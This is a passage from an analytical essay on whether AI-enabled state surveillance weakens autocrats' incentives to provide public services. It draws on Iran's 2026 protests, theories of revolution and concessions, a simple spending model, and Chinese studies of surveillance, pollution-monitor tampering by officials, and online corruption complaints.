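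Estimates of the number of people killed differ widely:

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, 21 January | 3,117 | Official count, including members of the security forces |
| Iran Human Rights, by 22 January | at least 3,428 | Killings that the organisation had documented |
| UN fact-finding mission, March | over 7,000 | A human rights organisation's estimate, including at least 200 members of the security forces |
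| British government bulletin | about 12,000 to 20,000 | Estimates for the period up to mid-January |

Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) rejects the official count and calls its own figure much too low. The British bulletin *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* helps to explain the gap, since by 28 January one human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was still investigating another 17,091. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the total may exceed 30,000. The communications shutdown and Iran's refusal to admit investigators make it impossible to settle on one number, but even the official count runs into the thousands. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded in September 2026 that the security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces",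 including at least 221 children, and that many of the abuses were crimes against humanity.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that extreme violence, not technological control, saved the regime. The sequence of events supports this conclusion. The shutdown also suggests that the government expected to make little use of surveillance at the height of the crisis, since it cut off the phones and messages it would otherwise have monitored. It apparently cared more about hiding what its forces were doing and stopping people from organising.

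The size of the protests protected people from being identified, but not from being shot. One human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. If two million took part, that would be about one in 40. Someone who protests alone on the Moscow metro has much more reason to expect the police to come to her home.

Iran is weaker evidence about whether surveillance lowers the risk of revolt at a given level of discontent. The cameras were there to enforce a dress code, and discontent had risen sharply with the economic crisis. Nobody knows how many smaller protests the state had prevented since 2022, or whether the uprising would have come sooner without surveillance. The regime's later record cannot answer the question either, because the United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February and killed its supreme leader,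 Ali Khamenei.

The uprising refutes the claim that a state with AI cameras has nothing to fear from its population, but it is compatible with the Chinese results. Facial recognition could reduce ordinary local protests by a quarter and still fail when millions of people share a grievance and see one another in the street. Iran's rulers then needed thousands of armed men willing to shoot, and they could not use cameras to make sure those men obeyed.

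## The argument that secure rulers have less reason to govern well

AI surveillance that prevents revolts makes government worse only if rulers had been providing services out of fear and provide less once they feel safe. Economists and political scientists studied whether rulers behave this way long before police had facial recognition. They disagree about how much fear matters, because some think rulers provide services mainly to make the country richer so that they can collect more tax.

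### Concessions to people who might revolt

During the nineteenth century, the elites of most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax the elites. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority can overthrow it. In some years a revolution would destroy so much that the poor do not attempt one, so the elite sets taxes at zero and the poor receive nothing. In the other years, which occur with probability q, revolution is a real danger and the elite has to offer the poor something.

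An offer of money may not be enough, because the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. Suppose that a poor household earns 10 a year, would have 12 a year after a revolution, and gets an extra 5 in each year when revolt is a threat. If revolt is a threat in eight years out of ten, the household can expect to average 14 a year and has no reason to revolt. If it is a threat in only one year out of ten, the household can expect 10.5 and would do better to revolt while it can. The elite can then prevent a revolution only by extending the vote, which lets the poor set taxes every year.

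The elite pays the poor only in dangerous years, so it would pay less if surveillance made those years rarer, and nothing if surveillance removed the danger completely. But if dangerous years became rare and one came anyway, the poor would have less reason to accept temporary payments, and the elite might have to share power.

Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in British history. Farm workers rioted across the country in 1830. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform the next year, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." His reform raised the number of voters to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote again, but the House of Commons felt no threat and was largely hostile. It agreed to an extension in 1867, after a sharp recession and riots in London's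 Hyde Park.

Elsewhere, elites made concessions without giving up power. Germany's elite faced a constant threat from the largest socialist party in Europe and introduced a welfare state instead of real democracy. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared that communism would spread from China. Neither became a democracy until much later.

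Unrest and reform in a country may have the same causes. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of Europe from 1820 to 1938, therefore measures the threat of revolution by revolutions in neighbouring countries, which could alarm a government whatever its own policies were. It finds strong support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that the threat of revolution leads governments to extend the vote, and some evidence that wars also led to wider voting rights. Aidt and Franck found a more complicated picture in Britain's reform of 1832. Violence affected the result of the 1831 election, which was essential to the reform. But when members of Parliament voted on the bill, peaceful demonstrations, meetings and petitions in their constituencies influenced them, and violence there did not.

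### A threat sent to 2,103 county governments

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested the effect of threats on something closer to an ordinary public service than nineteenth-century voting rights. They posted requests on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments for help obtaining Dibao, a payment for people with very low incomes. Some posts, chosen at random, hinted at collective action. Others threatened to report the county to higher officials or said that the writer was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

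According to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, the counties responded at these rates:

| Version of the request | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 23% | 15% |
| Hint of collective action | 31% | 23% |
| Threat to report to higher officials | 30% | 19% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 26% | 19% |

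Chen and colleagues estimate that each of the two threats raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Party loyalty had no statistically significant effect on it.

This is good evidence that pressure from citizens makes officials more responsive, though the study measured only whether they replied with information, not whether anyone received money. Fear explains only part of their behaviour, since almost a quarter of counties answered a request with no threat in it.

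The county officials were concerned about their own careers, not about a crowd overthrowing the Communist Party. A protest can damage an official's chances of promotion, so the ruler's fear of unrest gives county officials a reason to prevent it. If surveillance made the leaders in Beijing less worried about protests, they might punish county officials less severely for them, and hinting at collective action would be less effective. Threatening to report a lazy official might still work, because leaders have other reasons to want officials to do their jobs.

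### How many supporters a ruler has to satisfy

Other theories start from the people who can remove a ruler without a revolution. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smaller group within it whose support the leader needs.

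A leader with 1,000 dollars could spend it on a public good worth 20 dollars to each person in the country, or divide it among her supporters. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them 100 dollars, which they will prefer to the public good. If she needs 100, she can give each only 10 dollars, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. Leaders of democracies need millions of supporters, so they have a much stronger reason to provide public goods than a general who needs the support of ten other generals.

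The size of the selectorate also matters, because a supporter who helps a rival into power cannot be sure that the rival will keep her afterwards. In the model, her chance of a place in the new leader's coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has ten members and the selectorate has 1,000, her chance is one in a hundred, so she will stay loyal even if the present leader gives her little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that loyalty lets leaders stay in power with less effort. A leader who is safe from supporters therefore serves them less well. According to the argument about surveillance, a ruler who is safe from the population will likewise serve it less well.

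In this theory, a ruler with a small coalition has little reason to provide services for the sake of her supporters. If she provides clinics for ordinary people, she must have another motive, which could be fear of revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add revolution to the theory in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. They find that fear can lead a ruler either to spend more on public goods, so that people have less to complain about, or to restrict "coordination goods". These are goods that help people to organise, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication.

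Restricting coordination goods also damages the economy, since traders and employers need to communicate too. Rulers who depend on taxing a productive population therefore tend to spend more, while those with few supporters and plenty of oil or foreign aid tend to impose restrictions.

Surveillance might lead to fewer internet shutdowns and travel restrictions, a benefit that the simple argument leaves out. A general shutdown, such as Iran's in January 2026, also cuts off people who have nothing to do with the protests. A ruler who could quickly find the organisers among millions of users would have less reason to disconnect everyone. However, surveillance would also make the remaining freedom less useful to opponents.

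### The bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation of public services that barely depends on the threat of revolt. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993), he describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he took their money every year and the bandits came only occasionally.

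A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose everything produce little. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and expects to stay there, gains more by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to produce more. He also gains by protecting them from other thieves and by paying for anything that raises their income enough to increase his tax revenue.

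Olson shows that this interest has a limit. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income stops spending when the last dollar raises national income by three dollars. He would build a road that costs 1 million dollars and raises national income by 4 million, because he would receive 1.33 million. If the same road raised national income by only 2 million, he would receive 667,000 dollars and would not build it, although the country would gain. The benefits to the population can still be enormous, especially when the alternative is anarchy.

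Olson doubted that people would overthrow a ruler merely because he made them suffer. Each rebel bears the whole risk but receives only a tiny share of the benefits of a successful revolution, so everyone prefers to let others rebel. He observed that resolute autocrats have survived while imposing terrible suffering, and that they usually fall for other reasons, such as disputes over succession. If he is right, surveillance does little to weaken a ruler's reasons to provide services, because fear of revolt was never the main one.

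Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that revolutionaries can exclude anyone who did not take part from the redistributed wealth. That assumption may hold for land, which the new rulers can give to their own followers, but it is harder to exclude people from a fairer legal system. Historical evidence suggests that Olson underestimated the threat of revolution. Elites made large concessions when they feared it, even if most people usually left rebellion to others.

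### A small model with both motives

A ruler may provide services because he fears revolt and because he can tax the growth they bring. The following model combines these two motives, using invented numbers for illustration.

The ruler spends g on services and receives revenue R if he stays in power. Surveillance has a strength, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (perfect). His risk of losing power is

(1 − s)/(1 + g),

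so both services and surveillance make him safer. He chooses g to maximise his expected revenue minus what he spends:

R × [1 − (1 − s)/(1 + g)] − g.

First suppose that revenue is fixed at 100, whatever he spends. One more unit of services is worth buying as long as it reduces his expected loss of revenue by more than one unit. That gain is 100(1 − s)/(1 + g)², and setting it equal to 1 gives the best level of spending:

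g = 10√(1 − s) − 1.

Without surveillance, the ruler spends 9 on services and has a 10 per cent risk of losing power. With s at 0.75, he spends 4 and the risk falls to 5 per cent. With s at 0.96, he spends 1, almost 90 per cent less than without surveillance, and the risk falls to 2 per cent.

Now suppose that services make the country more productive, so that when the ruler spends g on them, revenue is 100 + 20√g. Each extra unit of spending then raises revenue by less than the one before. With perfect surveillance, the ruler has no fear of revolt, but he still spends 100, because up to that point each extra unit brings in at least one unit of revenue. Without surveillance he spends about 104, so surveillance of any strength makes almost no difference to his spending.

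In an intermediate case, services raise revenue only a little, and revenue is 100 + 4√g. The table shows the best level of spending in all three cases.

| Strength of surveillance | Revenue does not depend on services | Services raise revenue a little | Services raise revenue a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 14 | 104 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 101 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 100 |

Public services benefit a ruler in two ways: they make him more likely to stay in power and keep his revenue, and they increase that revenue. Surveillance makes services less useful for staying in power, but slightly raises the value of the extra revenue because he is more likely to be in power to collect it. A ruler secured by surveillance therefore cuts the services he provided only for fear of losing power, and keeps those that raise enough revenue to cover their cost. The harm depends mainly on how much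 of the country's public spending falls into each group. If the ruler's revenue does not depend on his citizens, almost all of that spending could be motivated by fear of losing power.

The result also depends on the assumption that surveillance finds opponents but gives the ruler no information about what people want. Suppose instead that it cannot prevent a revolt directly but shows him which grievances matter most, so that each unit of spending reassures people as much as four units did before. With revenue fixed at 100, his risk is now 1/(1 + 4g), and his best choice is to spend 4.75. Spending has fallen by nearly half, from 9 to 4.75, but it does as much good as 19 units would have done without the information. Lower spending alone is therefore not proof of worse government. A real system could both find opponents and reveal grievances, and whether citizens gained would depend on whether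 the ruler used it more to find complaints or to find the people making them. Xu argues that the ruler will replace benefits with targeted repression.

### Whether safer rulers provide less

If security makes rulers complacent, services should get worse as a ruler becomes more firmly established. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita explain in *Political Life Cycles* why this might happen. A new leader comes to power with the help of people she does not fully trust, and replaces some of them as she learns whom she likes. Her supporters know they may be replaced, so at first she has to reward them well. Those who remain after several years can expect to keep their positions, which makes them more loyal and more willing to suppress a revolt. A revolt is then less likely to succeed, and the leader can reduce both her supporters' rewards and public services.

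Melnick and colleagues tested this argument with data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Between a leader's first and tenth years in office, public goods provision fell by about 0.1 standard deviations and freedom of assembly by about 0.2, while the share of benefits going to selected supporters rose. These changes were small compared with differences between political systems. Countries with a large winning coalition provided about 0.4 standard deviations more public goods than those with a small one.

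The evidence is weaker for services than for freedoms. When the researchers compared each leader only with their own earlier record, freedom of assembly still fell and torture still increased, but the decline in public goods was no longer statistically significant. Spending on health, education and defence also showed no significant decline. Their main measure of public goods records how equally different political groups can use public services, so it would not detect a government that gave everyone equally bad schools. Leaders also change in other ways over ten years, such as growing older and perhaps running out of ideas.

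A ruler can also gain security by living far from most of the population. A crowd in the capital is more dangerous to him than the same crowd 500 kilometres away, which is one reason Louis XIV moved from Paris to Versailles after the rebellions of his youth. *Capital Cities, Conflict, and Misgovernance* (Campante, Do and Guimaraes, 2015) measures how far people live from their capital in countries around the world and compares this with the World Bank's governance ratings.

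They found that autocracies with isolated capitals had less effective and less accountable governments, more corruption and weaker rule of law. These autocracies were no less stable, as one would expect if distance protected rulers from the consequences of governing badly. They also spent less on their armed forces, so distance may have reduced the need for soldiers. Isolated capitals were not associated with worse government in established democracies, where a ruler's safety depends on voters rather than distance from crowds.

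Distance, like surveillance, protects a ruler without improving anyone's life. But Campante and colleagues do not claim to have shown that isolation causes bad government. Rulers choose where to put their capitals, and one who intends to govern badly has more reason to choose a remote site. He also loses less by cutting himself off from the main cities if the economy is poorly run. Together, the two studies make it plausible that security weakens the incentive to govern well, but neither separates the effect of protection against revolt from other factors.

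### Rulers who can afford to wait

Security could also improve government by letting a ruler plan further ahead. A ruler who expects to fall next year has reason to seize factories, refuse to repay loans and print money, because somebody else will deal with the consequences. Olson writes that such a ruler becomes a roving bandit again. He thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why a hereditary monarchy might serve them better than a dictatorship with no clear successor.

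Suppose an irrigation scheme costs 100 and will bring 200 in taxes to whoever is in power ten years later. If the ruler has a 10 per cent risk of losing power each year, his chance of lasting ten years is 35 per cent, so he can expect only 70 and will not build it. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, his chance is 82 per cent, so he can expect 163 and will build it. Surveillance that reduced his risk from 10 to 2 per cent would therefore give farmers an irrigation scheme they would otherwise lack.

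This is the best theoretical reason to expect surveillance to improve some services, and it applies to schools, railways and anything else that takes years to produce benefits. But the ruler gains only from projects that eventually produce revenue, so expecting to rule longer gives him no reason to care for people who will never pay much tax. Street cameras also do little about illness, a coup or a disputed succession, any of which can shorten his expected time in office. If he worries most about these dangers, protection against revolt will hardly change his plans.

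To invest, people also have to believe that the ruler will not take what they build. No court can enforce an autocrat's promise to respect property, because he can overrule the court. Olson therefore expected even a well-run autocracy to grow quickly only for one or two rulers' lifetimes. Surveillance might worsen this problem, since a government that can see every bank account and suppress complaints can confiscate property more easily. Investors who fear this will keep their money abroad even if the ruler is secure.

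### Good intentions and claims to legitimacy

Some rulers may want their people to be healthy and well educated whether or not this keeps them in power. In the model, such a ruler values services as well as revenue. If he values services at 6√g and revenue is fixed at 100, he spends 9 on them even with perfect surveillance, as much as a selfish ruler spends with no surveillance.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider a similar explanation for the spread of voting rights, which they call the Enlightenment view. According to this view, elites extended the vote because their values had changed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution mattered more when elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to the poor.

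Good intentions are also an unreliable replacement for fear, because nothing in an autocracy ensures that the next ruler will share them. A surveillance system built under a conscientious ruler will protect a negligent successor just as well. Rulers often have expensive aims that do not help their citizens. Olson thought that autocrats' pursuit of military power, prestige and territory cost their countries more than their palaces did. A ruler who is safe from revolt is freer to pursue whatever he wants, so a good ruler may govern better and a bad one worse.

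Many autocrats also justify their rule by its results, such as safe streets and rising incomes. Xu notes that most stable autocracies keep people satisfied with social order and broad, long-term growth. A government that has promised growth for decades may find it hard to abandon that promise, even after it acquires better surveillance.

But such a government needs people's approval for some purpose. If it needs approval to prevent revolt, it seeks approval for the same reason it provides services, and surveillance makes approval less necessary. Approval may also persuade people to pay taxes honestly, obey officials without being forced and report crimes. Surveillance can compel some of this behaviour, but it cannot make a teacher work hard, for example. To that extent, a secure ruler still has a reason to earn approval.

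However, a ruler can choose the results by which people judge him. A fast railway and a low crime rate make good publicity, whereas few people outside a village will notice that its clinic has no doctor. If the government controls the news, it can also claim results it has not achieved. The need for legitimacy therefore gives a ruler more reason to deliver visible achievements than to provide the services that particular groups ask for.

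### Losing responsiveness before efficiency

A ruler who lives from taxes will keep the port open and teach future workers to read, because both raise his revenue. He has no such reason to pay for a hospice, compensate people for a polluted river or send a bus to a village of pensioners. If he does these things because he fears discontent, he can cut them first when surveillance makes him safer. Surveillance also makes him less likely to build Olson's second road, which would earn the country $2 million and him $667,000. He will not build it for the money, and he has less need to calm an angry province with it.

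The main danger is therefore to responsiveness. The effect on efficiency is harder to predict because of corruption. Theft by officials reduces a ruler's tax revenue, but in the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, corruption can also be how he pays his supporters. If he awards a hospital contract to a general's brother at twice the normal price, the public pays double for the hospital, but the general stays loyal. Public anger limits how much corruption a ruler can allow, and surveillance that made this anger less dangerous to him would let him allow more. This is consistent with the finding by Campante and colleagues that governments in isolated capitals are less effective and more corrupt.

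A ruler also needs a state that can carry out his decisions. *When Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods* (2026), a study of 95 autocracies between 1970 and 2015, found that those that introduced party competition tended to provide fewer public goods, unless they had a strong state. Pressure achieves little on a government that cannot collect taxes or run a health service. The databases that identify opponents could also help a government find people who owe taxes or qualify for benefits. AI surveillance may therefore make a state better able to serve its citizens while giving the ruler less reason to do so.

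## Public services under surveillance: what the studies found

In Xu's theory, a ruler's discontented subjects are either radicals or moderates. Radicals dislike the regime enough to organise a protest. There are more moderates, and they may join a protest, but better services can persuade them to stay at home. Winning over a radical costs more than imprisoning him, so the ruler relies on services only as long as he cannot identify the radicals.

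Suppose a district has 1,000 discontented people, ten of them radicals. A clinic that would keep the moderates from protesting costs $100,000, and detaining one person costs $1,000. If the police can't identify the radicals, they can be sure of stopping a protest only by detaining all 1,000 people. That would cost $1 million, so the ruler builds the clinic. If surveillance gives the police a list of 50 names that includes all ten radicals, detaining everyone on it costs $50,000, and the ruler saves money by not building the clinic. Four in five people on the list are moderates, but the arrests still save money as long as they don't provoke more people than they stop. A ruler could therefore start to replace services with arrests well before his surveillance became accurate.

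Xu expects this in stable autocracies with limited budgets. A rentier state may have enough money to buy off many people individually.

### A test in Chinese counties

Chinese county leaders face some of the same choices as a national ruler. Counties have about half a million residents on average, and their governments keep part of the taxes they collect and decide how to spend it. County leaders are more likely to win promotion if they keep order, and money they save on welfare can go to large construction projects that impress their superiors.

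Golden Shield, the police surveillance system, reached some counties before others. Xu used this difference in timing to compare the change over time in counties with a finished system to the change in counties without one, a method called difference-in-differences. If security spending rose by 50 per cent in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The method assumes that spending would have changed equally in both groups without the system.

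Xu studied the database phase using county budgets from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectural police bureaus for completing this phase. Xu inferred from the awards that these prefectures had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 or so finished later.

Counties in the award-winning prefectures then spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the basic comparison would predict. Because spending in one year depends heavily on spending the year before, Xu also tried a method that accounts for the previous year's spending, and got 3.6 per cent. The true effect should lie between these two figures if either method describes the counties correctly. When Xu gave more weight to comparison counties whose earlier spending had followed a similar path, the estimate was 6.9 per cent.

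Because higher security spending does not prove that the police arrested more opponents, Xu also studied detentions during the street-camera phase. He used 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US government commission's database of political prisoners. Counties in the camera pilot detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties, against an average of 0.13. That is only about 60 additional detentions a year across all the pilot counties, but the database includes only cases that human rights organisations have heard about. The increase remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political detentions are most common.

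By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras. He could not tell from his data which explanation was right.

### What happened to services

The table shows how spending and services in counties with completed surveillance systems differed from what the comparison counties would predict.

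| Measure | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Database phase, per county and year** | | |
| Security spending | +28.8 million yuan | Yes |
| Welfare spending | −30.7 million yuan | Yes |
| Agricultural spending | −9.9 million yuan | Yes |
| Education spending | −4.3 million yuan | No |
| **Camera phase** | | |
| Hospital beds | −2.4% | Yes |
| Welfare centres | +0.6% | No |
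| Beds in welfare centres | −0.4% | No |
| Primary school pupils | +0.6% | No |
| Middle school pupils | +0.1% | No |
| Grain output | −4.7% | Yes |
| Oil crop output | −10.8% | Yes |
| Cotton output | −12.1% | Only at the 10 per cent level |

Xu points out that services could still have grown despite the negative figures. A county that would otherwise have gone from 1,000 hospital beds to 1,200 would have reached about 1,171. Residents would have seen their hospital grow and had no way of knowing it might have grown more.

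The results for welfare and schools fit the idea that a safer ruler first cuts services that bring in little revenue, but the results for farming don't, because farming produces income and support for it also fell behind. Counties may simply have had less freedom to cut education, because they had to pay for compulsory schooling. Pupil numbers are also a poor measure of school quality, since a county can enrol every child and still neglect its school buildings.

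### How far the county study supports the theory

The evidence is stronger for repression than for services. Before the cameras arrived, detentions in the last group of pilot counties followed almost the same trend as in counties that never joined. The pilot counties were spread across all 31 provinces to demonstrate the system, and earlier political arrests did not predict which counties joined. The award-winning prefectures of the database phase are less convincing as evidence, because a police bureau that finishes a national project early may have an ambitious chief who would have obtained a larger budget anyway.

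A county might also cut welfare because it had to pay for more police, not because its leaders felt safer. Xu rejects this explanation because spending on welfare, education and agriculture together fell behind by about 45 million yuan, roughly 60 per cent more than the increase in security spending. However, that total includes education, where the difference could be due to chance. The welfare estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8 million to 54 million yuan.

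The comparison holds each county's total spending constant, so extra money for the police had to come from another part of the budget even if security had no effect on the leaders' motives. Citizens lose the same amount either way, but the loss supports the claim that safer rulers have less reason to provide services only if security did change those motives.

Of the five camera-phase measures that concern health, welfare and schooling, only hospital beds changed detectably. Even if the cameras had no effect, five independent measures would produce at least one statistically significant result about 23 per cent of the time. The other declines were in crops. Xu uses harvests as an indirect measure of government support for farming, but they also depend on the weather and on how many farmers leave for the cities.

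He also uses the harvests to answer the objection that surveillance might let counties provide the same services for less money. He argues that street cameras in towns are unlikely to have made rural services more efficient, so efficiency cannot explain the decline. But that makes it harder to explain why the cameras affected farming at all, unless county leaders who felt safer in town cut their support for farmers.

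The camera pilots also began in three waves. When starting dates differ, the usual difference-in-differences calculation partly compares counties that started late with those that started early. If the effect in the early counties is still growing, the estimate can be too small or even have the wrong sign. More than three-quarters of counties never joined the pilot, which limits this bias. The budget results avoid it because they use a single starting date, but they cover only two years after that date.

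The study provides little direct evidence about AI because its welfare figures end in 2007, before Golden Shield included any AI. Its hospital and school figures also exclude city districts, which make up more than a third of all county-level units, even though the camera project was mainly urban.

### What automatic pollution monitors revealed

A ruler can also use monitoring to learn which services are failing and which officials are lying to him. He needs the information because he relies on local officials to carry out his policies, and they have reasons to hide their failures. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In China, the central government bases promotions partly on whether local leaders meet targets, which encourages them to work harder and also to cheat.

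Air pollution was one such target. Local environmental bureaus used to send readings from their own monitoring stations to the central authorities, who did not check them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report lower numbers. From 2012 the government connected the stations to a national system that transmitted readings in real time and raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations did not match.

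In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) examined readings of PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) from 654 stations in 123 cities around the day each city joined the system. The equipment that measured PM10 stayed the same, so new instruments could not explain a sudden change in the readings.

Reported PM10 rose immediately after automation by an average of about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Of the 74 cities the researchers could examine individually, 33 had a statistically significant increase. Poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more pollution.

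Carelessness is unlikely to explain the underreporting, because officials had mainly understated PM10, the pollutant that affected their record. It determined a city's official pollution score more than 90 per cent of the time. When the monitoring stations became automatic, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change.

Greenstone and colleagues checked whether the higher readings lasted by comparing cities that had automated their stations with cities that had not yet. They used a single starting date, which avoids the problem with Xu's three waves, and found that reported pollution was still higher up to a year later.

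Residents gained information too. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect the publicity that came with the new system, but people had probably been buying too little protection while their city published false readings.

In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng found that automatic pollution monitors led officials to enforce pollution rules more often against local firms and to choose their targets better. Total pollution fell. These effects came from officials who had incentives to perform. This is good evidence that automatic monitoring can make an autocracy govern better, even when it doesn't identify individual citizens.

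### How officials adapted to the monitors

Local governments soon learned to concentrate on cleaning the air where Beijing measured it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to compare areas near automatic monitors with areas farther away. Pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2 per cent relative to the other areas. A city's reported average therefore improved more than the air most residents breathed.

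Some officials interfered with the equipment. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the air samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. Elsewhere they sprayed water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government therefore transferred the operation of about 1,500 stations from local authorities to six private firms. It also paid the running costs, so cities would have no financial hold over the firms.

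Cities found another way to pay the firms that ran their monitoring stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform a city was 16.6 percentage points more likely to have awarded a separate contract to the firm that ran its stations. The rate before the reform was 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were under 58, young enough to be promoted again before retirement.

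After a city signed one of these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite measurements did not change. A 2026 presentation of *Strategic Capture of Monitors* puts the fall in reported PM2.5, the finer particles, at 6 per cent. The probability that a polluter near a station faced enforcement also fell by 44 per cent relative to polluters farther away. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in cities that signed, collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement from the reform.

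Lin Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, questions whether the contracts were bribes. A city that already works with a firm may find it convenient to hire the same firm to look after its other monitors. The satellite data also have a resolution of only ten kilometres. If a city moved a polluting workshop a few kilometres from the station, the air at the station would improve, but the satellite might detect no change. Lin Yang adds that even if the contracts were bribes, the reform made cheating more expensive, because officials who had once simply altered the readings now had to hand out contracts.

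In 2018 the authorities in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, discovered that people had blocked the samplers, sprayed the sensors and blown air at them with electric fans. This reduced the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. Lin Yang reports that police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the private operator. A former director went to prison for two years.

Officials in democracies cheat as well. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* finds that a monitor in Jersey City, in the United States, took 33 per cent fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. In an autocracy, however, local newspapers and opposition parties have little freedom to expose the cheating, so the ruler depends more heavily on his own monitors.

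### Corruption complaints on social media

Citizens can also monitor officials by complaining in public. Qin and colleagues found that the Weibo posts they had used to study protests contained many accusations against local officials. They estimate that about 668,000 posts discussed a specific case of corruption before the government acted on it. Posts about officials who wore Rolex watches or lived in mansions led to investigations and dismissals.

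To see whether the accusations were informative, the researchers compared 200 politicians charged with corruption to 480 similar politicians who had not been charged. Both groups appeared in about the same number of posts two to seven months before the charges. But politicians who later faced charges appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also mentioned corruption, versus 0.4 for the others.

Qin and colleagues suggest investigating every politician whom at least one post has linked to corruption. This would have selected 192 politicians, of whom 67 later faced charges, and missed the other 133 who were charged. That is only slightly better than choosing politicians at random. The researchers had assembled a group in which 29 per cent faced charges, so 192 names drawn at random would have included about 56 of them. Counting how many times people accuse a politician works better than checking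 whether anyone has, but still finds only the minority who attract attention online.

A charge is also an imperfect sign of guilt. The leadership may prosecute a politician because he has lost a power struggle, and it could allow or plant accusations against him beforehand. Qin and colleagues looked for this in the case of Bo Xilai, a senior politician who fell from power in 2012. They found that censors had removed posts about him generally, not just favourable ones, and found no build-up of corruption stories before his fall.

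Weibo is useful to Beijing partly because local officials do not control its censorship. They control the local press and write the internal reports, but central authorities regulate what private companies delete from social media. Local officials can still threaten people who post, although this may draw more attention to the accusation. Qin and colleagues conclude that social media are most likely to help where citizens and the central government want the same thing, such as less theft by county officials. They found few posts that criticised the top leaders.

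The benefits come with a danger for the ruler. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that Weibo spread protests and strikes from city to city, despite censorship. It also helped protests about one issue, such as corruption, lead to protests about another, such as the environment.

AI surveillance could make an authoritarian ruler more willing to let people complain about potholes and bribes. If he expects to identify organisers in time, he has less reason to fear what people will do after complaining. This is perhaps the most plausible way surveillance could make a government more responsive. But people may stop posting when they know that the police can identify them. From March 2012, Weibo users were supposed to give the company their real names. In 2013 the total number of posts fell by about 30 per cent, but the number about conflicts, protests,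 strikes and corruption hardly changed. This suggests that the rule did not silence critics, though the companies had still not fully applied it three years after it came into force.

### Complaints that never reach the top

Information from citizens often passes through the officials it concerns. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) obtained internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and higher officials, and compared them with citizens' online complaints to see which complaints the agency had withheld.

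According to Stanford News (2018), officials were less likely to report accusations of embezzlement, graft or violence by city officials than complaints about pollution or education. Pan and Chen considered innocent explanations, including that the accusations were hearsay or too minor to report.

Selective forwarding of complaints affects government performance because it gives the ruler a distorted picture. He might learn, for example, that a school needs a new roof but not that the mayor stole the money for the old one, and then send the same mayor more money. Better software for sorting complaints would not help if the mayor's colleagues decided which ones to forward.

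Threatening to report officials to their superiors still has some effect, since it drew more replies from county governments in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Officials would have little reason to respond to the threat if such reports never arrived. Officials can block some complaints and still answer others, because answering a request for welfare payments harms a county official much less than admitting to theft.

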